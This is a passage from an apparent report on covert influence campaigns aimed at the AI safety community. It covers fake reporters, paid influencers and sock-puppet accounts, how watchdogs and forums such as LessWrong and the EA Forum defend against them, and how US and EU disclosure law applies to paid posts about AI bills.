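The campaigns' most direct effect is to take up researchers' time. After Acutus, a safety researcher who gets an email from an unfamiliar reporter has to check that the reporter exists. The check may take only ten minutes, but a small organisation gets many such requests, and a researcher who stops answering strangers will also turn away honest reporters from small outlets. Answering a false accusation takes longer and can spread the accusation further.

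OpenAI's subpoenas persuaded few people that Elon Musk was secretly funding its critics, and if anything they brought those critics more publicity. They were still a heavy burden for The Midas Project, because legal costs fall hardest on small groups. A company could consider such a subpoena worthwhile even if it failed to persuade the public, although there is no proof that OpenAI reasoned this way.

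Fear is harder to measure because the main evidence is what people don't say. Anyone who read that Acutus had apparently contacted John Sherman's clients could conclude that they too might lose clients or a job if they spoke about AI risk. Prominent advocates such as Johnston and Nathan Calvin have kept speaking, but they are the people least likely to be scared off. Better evidence would come from an anonymous yearly survey of junior researchers and congressional staff on whether they had turned down an interview, softened a public statement or avoided a subject, and why.

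The campaigns' longest-lasting effect may be distrust within the community. People who know that some accounts are fake may start to suspect a newcomer with unusual opinions, or a colleague who changes their mind after getting a new job or grant. Some suspicion is sensible, but AI safety depends on people sharing unfinished work and admitting mistakes. They will do less of both if they think a hostile stranger is collecting quotes to use against them.

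## How AI safety groups and forums protect themselves

The community's most productive defence so far has been exposing campaigns, and a few small organisations do most of that work. Its other defences are more routine and need fewer resources. Groups check who is behind an email or a coalition, moderators police the forums, and organisations disclose their own interests before opponents can reveal them.

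### The investigators and who pays them

Model Republic's investigators usually start with something an operator left in public, such as website code, a tracking link or a repeated phrase, and look for records that connect it to a company. They rarely start with an inside source, but targets do bring them leads. The Acutus investigation began when Encode's Nathan Calvin forwarded the email from "Michael Chen" to Johnston. Transformer relies more on documents that sponsors or platforms have to publish, such as tax filings and advertising data. Taylor Lorenz learns about deals firsthand because marketing agencies offer her the same ones they offer other creators.

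These methods work best on careless operators. The people behind Acutus left their editing software in code that any visitor could read, and the next operator will probably avoid that mistake. Urban Legend has to count clicks to pay its influencers, but it could count them on the client's website, where outsiders would find the tracking much harder to see.

Model Republic published the data behind its Urban Legend investigation in a public explorer, so people who distrust the Midas Project can check the evidence themselves. This is the best answer a partisan watchdog can give to doubts about its motives. The links still can't show who hired the agency, and the findings were reported with more certainty as they spread. A day later, the news site Cybernews ran *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026), whose headline states the payments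 as fact, although Dowdell had written only that they were "likely".

The same caution applies to *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which Johnston published in Model Republic six days before Dowdell's investigation. It describes a network that promoted Nvidia and attacked export controls in thousands of posts, and traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Even if Johnston is right about the operator, that doesn't show who the client was.

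The Midas Project spent less than $25,000 in its first months, according to *The Midas Project*, a page Johnston wrote on the fundraising site Manifund in about late 2024. Most of its money came from individuals, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some institutions had found the group hard to support because its adversarial work created legal and reputational risks. OpenAI's subpoena the following year suggests that the legal risk was real. There seems to be no public list of the group's current donors, and American charities don't have to name donors in their public tax filings.

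The Midas Project's donation page bans industry money from companies and their leaders, but not from other employees. An ordinary researcher at Anthropic could therefore donate to the group, though nothing suggests that one has. The Tarbell Center refuses money from those employees too.

The Midas Project also co-led a petition against OpenAI in its first year, and a watchdog that campaigns against a company will scrutinise that company more closely than its rivals. This affects which influence campaigns are exposed more than it affects the accuracy of any one finding. For example, The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI safety groups, publicised the origins of Humans First, which the Midas Project had less reason to investigate.

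One donor helps to pay for several of the community's defences. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the grants that its evaluators recommended to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder:

| Recipient | Part in the community's defences | Recommended for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong | $1,311,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Publishes Transformer | $783,000 |
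| Encode | Passed on the "Michael Chen" email | $516,000 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Runs the EA Forum | $117,000 |

These four grants total about $2.7 million, or 8% of the $34.33 million that the evaluators recommended in that round. About $700,000 of the $2.7 million depended on the recipients raising matching donations. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so his money isn't wholly separate from the industry. If he were accused of running a hidden campaign, none of the four organisations would be a disinterested source, though none of this shows that he directs any of them.

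Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, has shown that a publication funded mostly by one side can still investigate that side. Its *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The terms of Anthropic's gift meant that this money could not have come from Anthropic. Public First Action declined to discuss its funders. Leading the Future's super PAC, by contrast, had named all its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 directly to one of Public First Action's super PACs and so appeared in its filings, told Transformer that Public First Action's arrangement "seems pretty standard".

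### Checking reporters, coalitions and invitations

Besides the loaded title and the offer of only written questions, another warning sign was Chen's generic email address, reporter@acutuswire.com, which is odd for a named journalist at an outlet that claims many contributors. These signs and an online search for his name would have given Calvin enough reason to decline the interview, even without an AI detector.

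Joseph Fuller, the Harvard professor who answered Acutus, had less reason than Calvin to be suspicious. Calvin works in a field with active enemies, whereas Fuller was discussing skills-based hiring, a subject on which he probably got many polite requests. Nobody has published the message Fuller received, and it may have contained fewer clues. But if he had checked Acutus's website before replying, he would have seen that the outlet was anonymous.

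Looking for an outlet's staff list is a good first check, but an operator can invent one in an afternoon, and a fake outlet can confirm that a reporter works for it. A better check is to look for work the reporter published elsewhere, preferably years earlier, and contact them through that publication rather than the address in the email. An honest newcomer may have no earlier work, so a safety group could offer them a written statement it would be happy to see published anywhere, and keep unpublished information for reporters it has verified.

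The most useful way to check a coalition is to ask its organisers in writing for its legal name and who pays for it. From the legal name alone, a group would have learned that OpenAI sponsored the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition and that the Digital First Project wasn't a separate nonprofit. A legal name wouldn't reveal the donors to a dark-money group, but it is still worth asking who pays, because an organiser who wants to hide the sponsor then has to refuse or lie in writing.

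Someone who gets an invitation with an attachment can guard against spear phishing by confirming the invitation through an address on the host's website before opening the attachment.

Groups could also tell each other about unusual approaches. PauseAI had heard from the same "Michael Chen" in February 2026, about two months before Calvin did. With a shared list, Calvin would have learned this immediately and might have found other recipients. Such a list would need some care, because a reporter who had only asked hostile questions could end up on it.

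### The rules on LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong tightened its rules on AI writing in March 2026. Writers must put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block that names the model. They may use AI for research or light editing without a label. Software scans the rest of each post and automatically rejects the post if that text scores too high for AI writing. LessWrong's moderators admitted that they had enforced their previous rule "very inconsistently" on established users, and now run the same scan on everyone. They also review newcomers' first submissions before publishing them, and LessWrong bars first-time writers from using AI text at all.

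The moderators mainly want a post to be testimony, so that a reader who asks why the writer is so confident gets an answer from someone who holds the belief. Influence operations were not their main concern, but this would also inconvenience an operator who runs twenty personas with a chatbot. Several readers complained early on, however, that the labeled blocks looked so much like ordinary text that they hadn't noticed them.

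The EA Forum allows AI text but labels it for readers. Its moderators used to require writers to disclose AI text that made up more than 10% of a post, but some writers disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Under the policy that EA Forum (2026) announced in July, the detector Pangram scans each post, and the site labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabelled. Writers can see the label while drafting and dispute it by email.

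In one of the policy's examples, a user who wants a reputation feeds popular posts into a language model and publishes its thoughtful-sounding replies, which is a likely way to build a false persona. The moderators treat this as spam and would ban the user. But neither forum's scan would catch an operator who paid a person to write the replies, and one patient writer might be enough because the forums are so small.

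The EA Forum deals with false identities mainly through its account rules. Users may use pseudonyms and have several accounts, but may not use those accounts to vote more than once on the same post, repeat the same opinion or impersonate someone. Bots must have "(bot)" in their names unless moderators have given permission in advance for them to appear human. An administrator checks a new user's first post before it can reach the front page. Users who want to privately message more than ten strangers about one subject should write a public post instead, which would make it harder to recruit members quietly.

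Moderators can look at IP addresses and voting histories only when they have strong reason to suspect serious abuse, and by default they don't check whether a banned user has another account. The Forum also forbids members from revealing who is behind a pseudonym, so members who investigate an account themselves have to take their suspicions to the moderators. These limits make a careful operator harder to catch, but they also protect junior researchers who want to criticise a future employer. Such researchers are probably far more common on the Forum than paid operators.

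Neither forum seems to publish regular totals of the accounts it removes for manipulation. The clearest figure comes from an EA Forum notice that it had banned eight accounts belonging to one user, who had downvoted posts and comments by Nonlinear, an organisation in the community, and upvoted criticism of it. In another case the moderators had "strong reason to believe" that a banned user had returned with a second account. Automatic checks can also flag innocent people. One member said the moderators had received an alert about how often he voted on another user's comments, and explained that he had been reading them to understand that person's views.

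The eight accounts were sock puppets, but the notice describes one person with a grievance and no hidden sponsor. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a confirmed influence operation on LessWrong or the EA Forum. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none has occurred, since moderators look mainly for AI-generated text and suspicious voting, and a skilled operator could avoid both.

### Declaring interests and checking signatures

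Funding statements let readers judge a source before an opponent reveals the source's donors. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names the publication's funders and states its belief that AI might pose risks to the whole of society. The policy also bars reporters from covering a company that employs their spouse, and bars staff from owning individual shares in companies that Transformer covers.

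These rules leave some gaps. Freelancers don't have to follow the ban on owning shares, although they must tell their editors about conflicts. Transformer also doesn't disclose friendships. Most newspapers don't either, but in a field where researchers, funders and reporters attend the same few conferences, a friendship could influence an article as much as a grant.

The EA Forum's closest equivalent to a disclosure rule is a general duty of honesty. Members are expected to give the true reasons for their beliefs and not to ask colleagues to vote for their organisation's posts. A commenter who hid a paying client would break the first rule, but the moderators would probably learn of it only through a leak. Disclosure also has to come early enough to be useful, as Epoch AI found when contributors to FrontierMath learned too late that OpenAI had paid for it.

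The organisers of an open letter can prevent crude forgeries like those on the 2023 pause letter by emailing a link to each signatory's work address and adding the name only after the person clicks it. They can confirm people without a public work address another way, such as by phone, or list them separately as unchecked. These checks don't show whether anyone paid a signatory to sign, so the organisers of a letter about AI policy should also ask signatories to declare relevant jobs, grants and investments.

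### Disavowing violence

A safety group can prepare for fake extremists such as John Doomer by publishing a statement that rejects violence, threats and sabotage. If a legislator later asks about a threatening post, the group can send the statement, say it has no connection with the account, and report the threat to the platform or the police. It shouldn't repost the threat, even to condemn it, because that would give the author a new audience.

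Critics can dismiss a statement issued after an attack as damage control, but not one from the year before. An older statement also helps people who don't reply when asked for one. Acutus held it against John Sherman's adviser that she hadn't condemned his remarks about burning data centres, when by its own account she had only not replied to its messages.

A disavowal can't prove that an account is fake. Build American AI's admission that a vendor ran several anonymous accounts discredited those accounts far more than any condemnation could have. A disavowal also achieves little if a group's own speakers ignore it, and Sherman's remarks were real, not an opponent's invention. If a group wants legislators to believe its disavowal, it has to ask speakers who ignore it for a retraction and drop anyone who refuses.

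### How suspicious to be

Some writers on LessWrong think the community greatly underestimates how easily others could manipulate it. One of their arguments is that people avoid ideas they associate with ridiculous or low-status people. An intelligence agency could therefore discourage an idea by getting such people to promote it, without having to rebut it. John Doomer could have had this effect on an undecided reader, whatever his author intended.

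Sceptics reply that human minds are much harder to exploit than software, and that most online manipulation aims to sell things or hold people's attention. They also doubt that AI companies would bother to manipulate AI safety researchers. They are probably right that nobody can control a researcher's thoughts with a few clever posts. But a contractor for Build American AI ran fake accounts, so the industry's allies have been more willing to use deception than the sceptics suggest. One reader of Johnston's article on Acutus took a middle position, praising the investigation but considering the site "largely inconsequential". The reader thought that teaching people to look up unfamiliar journalists would prevent most of the harm.

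Others are more worried about insiders. One experienced member argued that people are more likely to meet skilful, deliberate deception in the AI safety community than in most other groups, and gave the crypto exchange FTX as an example. Another member replied that in ten years they had never seen colleagues plan such deception. They said their own organisation tests its messages on volunteers but is strict about stating its real beliefs and uncertainties. The comparison with other groups is one person's impression, but FTX is a good example because its founder was one of the movement's best-known donors, and checks on strangers would not have stopped him.

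Suspicion of strangers also does harm, because most of the people suspected are honest. Suppose that five of every 1,000 new accounts belong to paid operators, and that experienced members suspect four of the five but also 5% of the honest newcomers. They would suspect about 50 honest people, so more than nine in ten of their suspicions would be wrong. Even if operators were ten times as common, slightly more than half would still be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever operators are rare and members judge by tone or opinion. General suspicion also makes it easier to dismiss honest critics as plants.

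The EA Forum's handling of the eight sock puppet accounts is a good model. The moderators had the voting records, so they could ban the person responsible without accusing anyone else, and readers could go on judging the criticism of Nonlinear by its evidence. Readers who noticed the surge of votes against Nonlinear could have accused its critics of running a campaign. They would have been partly right, but some of the critics the sock puppets upvoted may have been sincere and correct.

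This division of labour works less well when a post depends on the writer's word. If an anonymous account claims to have seen misconduct inside an AI company, readers can't judge the claim without knowing whether the writer worked there. A moderator or journalist could check the writer's employment privately and confirm it without publishing a name. Until someone does, readers should treat the claim as unverified without calling the writer a plant.

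## Disclosure laws, platform rules and company policies

Much of the concealment in these campaigns appears to be legal in the United States. Federal disclosure rules mainly cover election spending, product advertising, direct lobbying of officials, and political work for foreign clients. If an American client pays someone to post about an AI bill, the post can fall outside all four categories.

### Paid posts and the Federal Election Commission

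The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires political committees to put their names on most online advertisements they pay for. When it updated its rules in December 2023, it exempted payments to individuals for creating or sharing political content. A super PAC therefore has to name itself in a video if it pays a platform to promote the video, but not if it pays a creator to post it.

The exemption dates from 2006, when the commission decided not to make bloggers disclose payments from campaigns. It reasoned that campaigns already reported the payments and that a special rule for bloggers would be unfair. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) explains that the first reason no longer holds because campaigns now usually pay an agency, so their reports name the agency and not the creators. The Biden and Harris campaign,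 for example, reported paying nearly $4 million to one agency that doesn't appear to list its influencers.

Two commissioners objected to the exemption at the time, pointing out that influencers must tell their audience when someone pays them to endorse toothpaste (Weber 2026, *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*). Weber's clearest example of the exemption in use is Chorus, a group on the Democratic side that offered influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that reportedly barred them from revealing the arrangement.

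The Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC in October 2025 to end the exemption, but the commission couldn't act because it needs four commissioners to hold meetings or approve enforcement, and it had had at most three since April 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the Senate was likely to confirm two more on 7 December 2026, raising the total from two to four. A commission of four would face a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Even with enough members, the FEC has often deadlocked along party lines.

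### Products, donors, lobbyists and foreign clients

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, advises creators to disclose a payment if a significant minority of viewers wouldn't expect it and knowing about it would affect how they judged the recommendation. This applies even when a creator criticises a competitor of the brand that pays her. A brand may supply pre-written posts, but they must reflect the creator's real experience. Build American AI's "I just learned" script would probably have failed that test.

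However, the FTC states that it "doesn't have jurisdiction over political advertisements". A creator should disclose a payment for praising a chatbot, but the FTC can't make her disclose one for opposing a law about chatbots. Megan Linke's video about using AI to organise her family was close to the boundary between the two. But a message in favour of American AI in general isn't obviously an advertisement for a particular product, so an FTC case against it would be difficult.

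Congress could end donor secrecy for 501(c)(4) groups that spend on elections. The Brennan Center, which wants stricter rules, points out that the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the government can require political spenders to name their donors. That holding was part of *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires professional lobbyists who contact officials directly to register and report their work. It doesn't cover grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2008 analysis *Grassroots Lobbying*, a firm that does only grassroots lobbying doesn't have to register, however much its client pays. Some earlier proposals would have made such firms register once clients paid them $25,000 or $50,000 in a quarter.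 Senators removed the grassroots provisions from the lobbying reform that Congress passed in 2007, and Congress does not appear to have closed the gap since.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies only if a foreign client is involved, and it is hard to tell how strictly the Justice Department will enforce it. In February 2025, the attorney general limited criminal charges under the Act and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Lawyers who advise clients on the Act describe its enforcement differently. Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, describe less emphasis on enforcement in 2025, while Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, see an "increasingly aggressive approach".

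The FARA rules may also change. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department was considering a final rule that would widen exemptions companies and law firms often use and clarify how to label digital media. But Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes recent department opinions that narrow important exemptions.

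### One paid post about an AI bill

Suppose AI investors fund a 501(c)(4) group, which pays a marketing agency $60,000. The agency keeps $10,000 and pays ten creators $5,000 each. The creators tell their followers that an AI bill in the US Senate would help China, and ask them to call their senators. Each post is labeled "ad" but doesn't name the group.

The group doesn't have to tell the public who its donors are. The agency doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, because it never contacts an official, and no federal rule makes the creators name the group. The group's tax return may show its payment to the agency, as American Resolve's did for Targeted Victory, but probably not until after the vote. If the group also employs lobbyists who meet senators, they must register, but the law doesn't make them report the creators' posts. A senator who gets 500 calls has no reliable way to find out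 who paid for the posts that prompted them.

Small changes to the example produce different duties:

| Change | Who must disclose | What they must disclose, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| A super PAC is the client | The super PAC | Its donors and its payment to the agency, to the FEC |
| The super PAC also pays a platform to promote the posts | The super PAC | Its name, to viewers |
| A chatbot company pays the creators to recommend its product | The company and the creators | The payment or other connection, to viewers |
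| A foreign company directs the campaign | The agency, and possibly the creators | The client and the work, to the Justice Department, with a label on the posts, unless an exemption applies |
| A candidate for governor of California is the client | The creators | That the campaign paid them, to viewers |

Build American AI did something close to the original example, except that the published excerpts from its videos don't mention a particular bill. On the known facts, neither the group nor its creators broke a federal disclosure rule.

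### California and the European Union

Since 2023, California has required creators to disclose when a political campaign has paid for a post, and Texas adopted a similar rule in 2024. California's law is hard to enforce because the state's campaign watchdog has to ask a court to order the creator to disclose the payment, which can take months. In August 2026, legislators were considering a bill to let the watchdog impose fines directly, of up to $5,000 per violation, according to *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026). The bill would allow fines against both creators and the committees that pay them. A $5,000 fine would cancel out what a creator earned from a video at SM4's rate, but a committee with millions of dollars could treat it as a routine expense.

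California's rules on ballot committees required OpenAI's child-safety coalition to name the company in its flyer for the ballot measure. The coalition's later recruitment material didn't name OpenAI, probably because the campaign had turned to the legislature and the ballot rules no longer applied. If so, state law required OpenAI to disclose its role in the ballot campaign but not in the legislative campaign, although it was paying for both.

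The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closer to covering the example of the AI bill because it applies to paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. Each message must carry a label that names the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls it, and give access to a notice with details such as the amount spent. If the ten creators were posting about a European bill, their followers could see which group had paid. But the notice describes the origin of the money only in general terms, so a donor who didn't control the group could stay anonymous.

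Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the regulation. This deprived honest campaigners of a cheap way to reach voters and may have made creators more attractive to all campaigners.

The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) adds that other European rules require labels on AI-generated content and give researchers access to data that no American law requires platforms to share. That access would have let researchers check X's announcement about 200 Chinese accounts.

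### Complaints and bills

The Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint about shell companies concerned two super PACs in Leading the Future's network, Think Big and American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the Center's claim that each had paid more than 90% of the money it spent to one of two Delaware corporations. The corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their official addresses.

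Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity or to hide from politicians that they worked for both parties. These are guesses, but the second motive would explain why a network with one super PAC for each party might hide its vendors. The FEC had too few members to open an investigation before the midterms.

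In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center made three broader recommendations in its study of the AI industry's election spending: stronger transparency rules that let people "follow the money", enforcement that keeps outside spending truly independent of candidates and parties, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Only the first deals directly with concealment. The third would do most to reduce the power of AI donors, but it would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or a constitutional amendment. It could also push donors towards activities that election law doesn't cover, such as paying creators to talk about bills.

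Two bills in Congress would improve disclosure but probably wouldn't cover Build American AI. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the first, the *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act*, in July 2026. It would require a clear disclaimer on any online post that a "political committee" pays someone to make, and the committee would have to tell the creator about the rule when it paid. A super PAC is a political committee, but a 501(c)(4) that mainly campaigns on issues usually isn't. Leading the Future, a super PAC, would therefore have to put its name on the posts it pays for, while Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), could probably continue to leave its name off.

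The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2026) would require groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections or judicial nominations to name donors who gave more than $10,000. It would also stop donors from hiding by passing money through a second organisation. This would expose some of Public First Action's unnamed donors, as well as donors on the industry's side. But a group that spent money only on a campaign about an AI bill could still keep its donors secret.

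Bauer (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, proposes limiting AI companies' political spending through a stronger restriction on government contractors, since many of these companies sell services to the government. He thinks the Supreme Court would probably accept one. Federal law has restricted contractors' political spending since 1940, but the restriction is weak. For example, Transformer reports that the AI company Perplexity, a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. A stronger rule could stop such donations, but if it applied only to companies, Greg Brockman could still give his own money.

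A law that covered the example would need to require firms paid to generate calls to legislators to register and name their clients, much as the proposals before 2007 would have done. It would also need to require each paid post to name the group behind it. The donors would remain secret, but the senator and the creators' followers would know which group had paid.

### The case against wider disclosure

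Disclosure can expose people to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. In 1995 it struck down an Ohio law that required people to put their names and addresses on political leaflets they wrote. In AI policy, an employee of an AI company who gave money to a watchdog might reasonably fear that the employer would find out, and OpenAI has subpoenaed several of its critics for information about their donors.

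The courts have been more willing to accept disclosure by people who are paid to influence legislation. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law and warned of special interests "masquerading as proponents of the public weal". In 2009 Judge Merrick Garland relied on that decision when his appeals court upheld newer lobbying rules. The Congressional Research Service concluded that courts would probably uphold a narrow law on paid grassroots lobbying too, although a group that could show it was likely to be harassed might win an exemption. That view may now be slightly optimistic, because in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the state.

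Dustin Torreverde, a creator in Southern California, raised a more practical objection, telling Austin that small creators like him would struggle if they had to hire lawyers. But naming a client takes one sentence, and the client or agency can supply the wording. A law limited to paid posts, with a high threshold for naming donors, would not affect anonymous critics or most small donors.

### Platforms and AI companies

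Private companies can set stricter rules than the government because the First Amendment limits only the government. Most social media platforms require some disclosure of paid political posts, but Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that enforcement varied and that some political ads got through even on platforms that banned them.

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where it believes an account is based. This can expose a foreign operator who poses as an American, though a VPN can disguise the location and X has acknowledged some errors. The labels don't help expose domestic campaigns. The creators who promoted Build American AI live in the United States, and sock puppets that a contractor ran from the United States would also have accurate labels.

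OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned using its products for political campaigning, lobbying, impersonation and election interference. Taken literally, the ban would cover a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to improve a campaign leaflet. OpenAI can't realistically enforce the ban against everyone, so it has to choose whom to pursue.

The ban became more important after April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its instructions for how models should behave, and investigations of misuse. One reasonable argument for the change is that operators can train small, free models to be persuasive, so holding back OpenAI's best model wouldn't stop them. But enforcing a usage ban requires OpenAI to decide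 which users to investigate, while a test before release applies to the model regardless of who will use it.

The influence operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 and in June and August 2026 came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None of OpenAI's announcements about them named an American political contractor, but this doesn't prove favouritism. Foreign operators are easier to recognise when they write prompts in Russian or Chinese and ask for posts that appear to come from Americans, while an American consultant's request for a persuasive post looks much like ordinary work. OpenAI may also ban domestic accounts without announcing it.

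OpenAI has a conflict of interest, since its president helps fund a network whose contractors have used a fake news site and sock puppets. If either contractor used ChatGPT for that work, it broke OpenAI's rules. X has a similar conflict, because its owner also runs an AI business. X publicised the Chinese accounts that had posted about AI and energy, but an outside investigator, not X, exposed Urban Legend's campaigns there.

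The Justice Department's enforcement may also depend on who benefits. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) predicts that the department's work on foreign agents will follow White House priorities more closely, and the White House has taken a side in the argument over AI safety. Regular figures on domestic enforcement would be a better test of the companies than another report about foreign accounts. OpenAI could publish how many American consultancies and advocacy groups it has banned for political campaigning, and whether any of them worked for Leading the Future.
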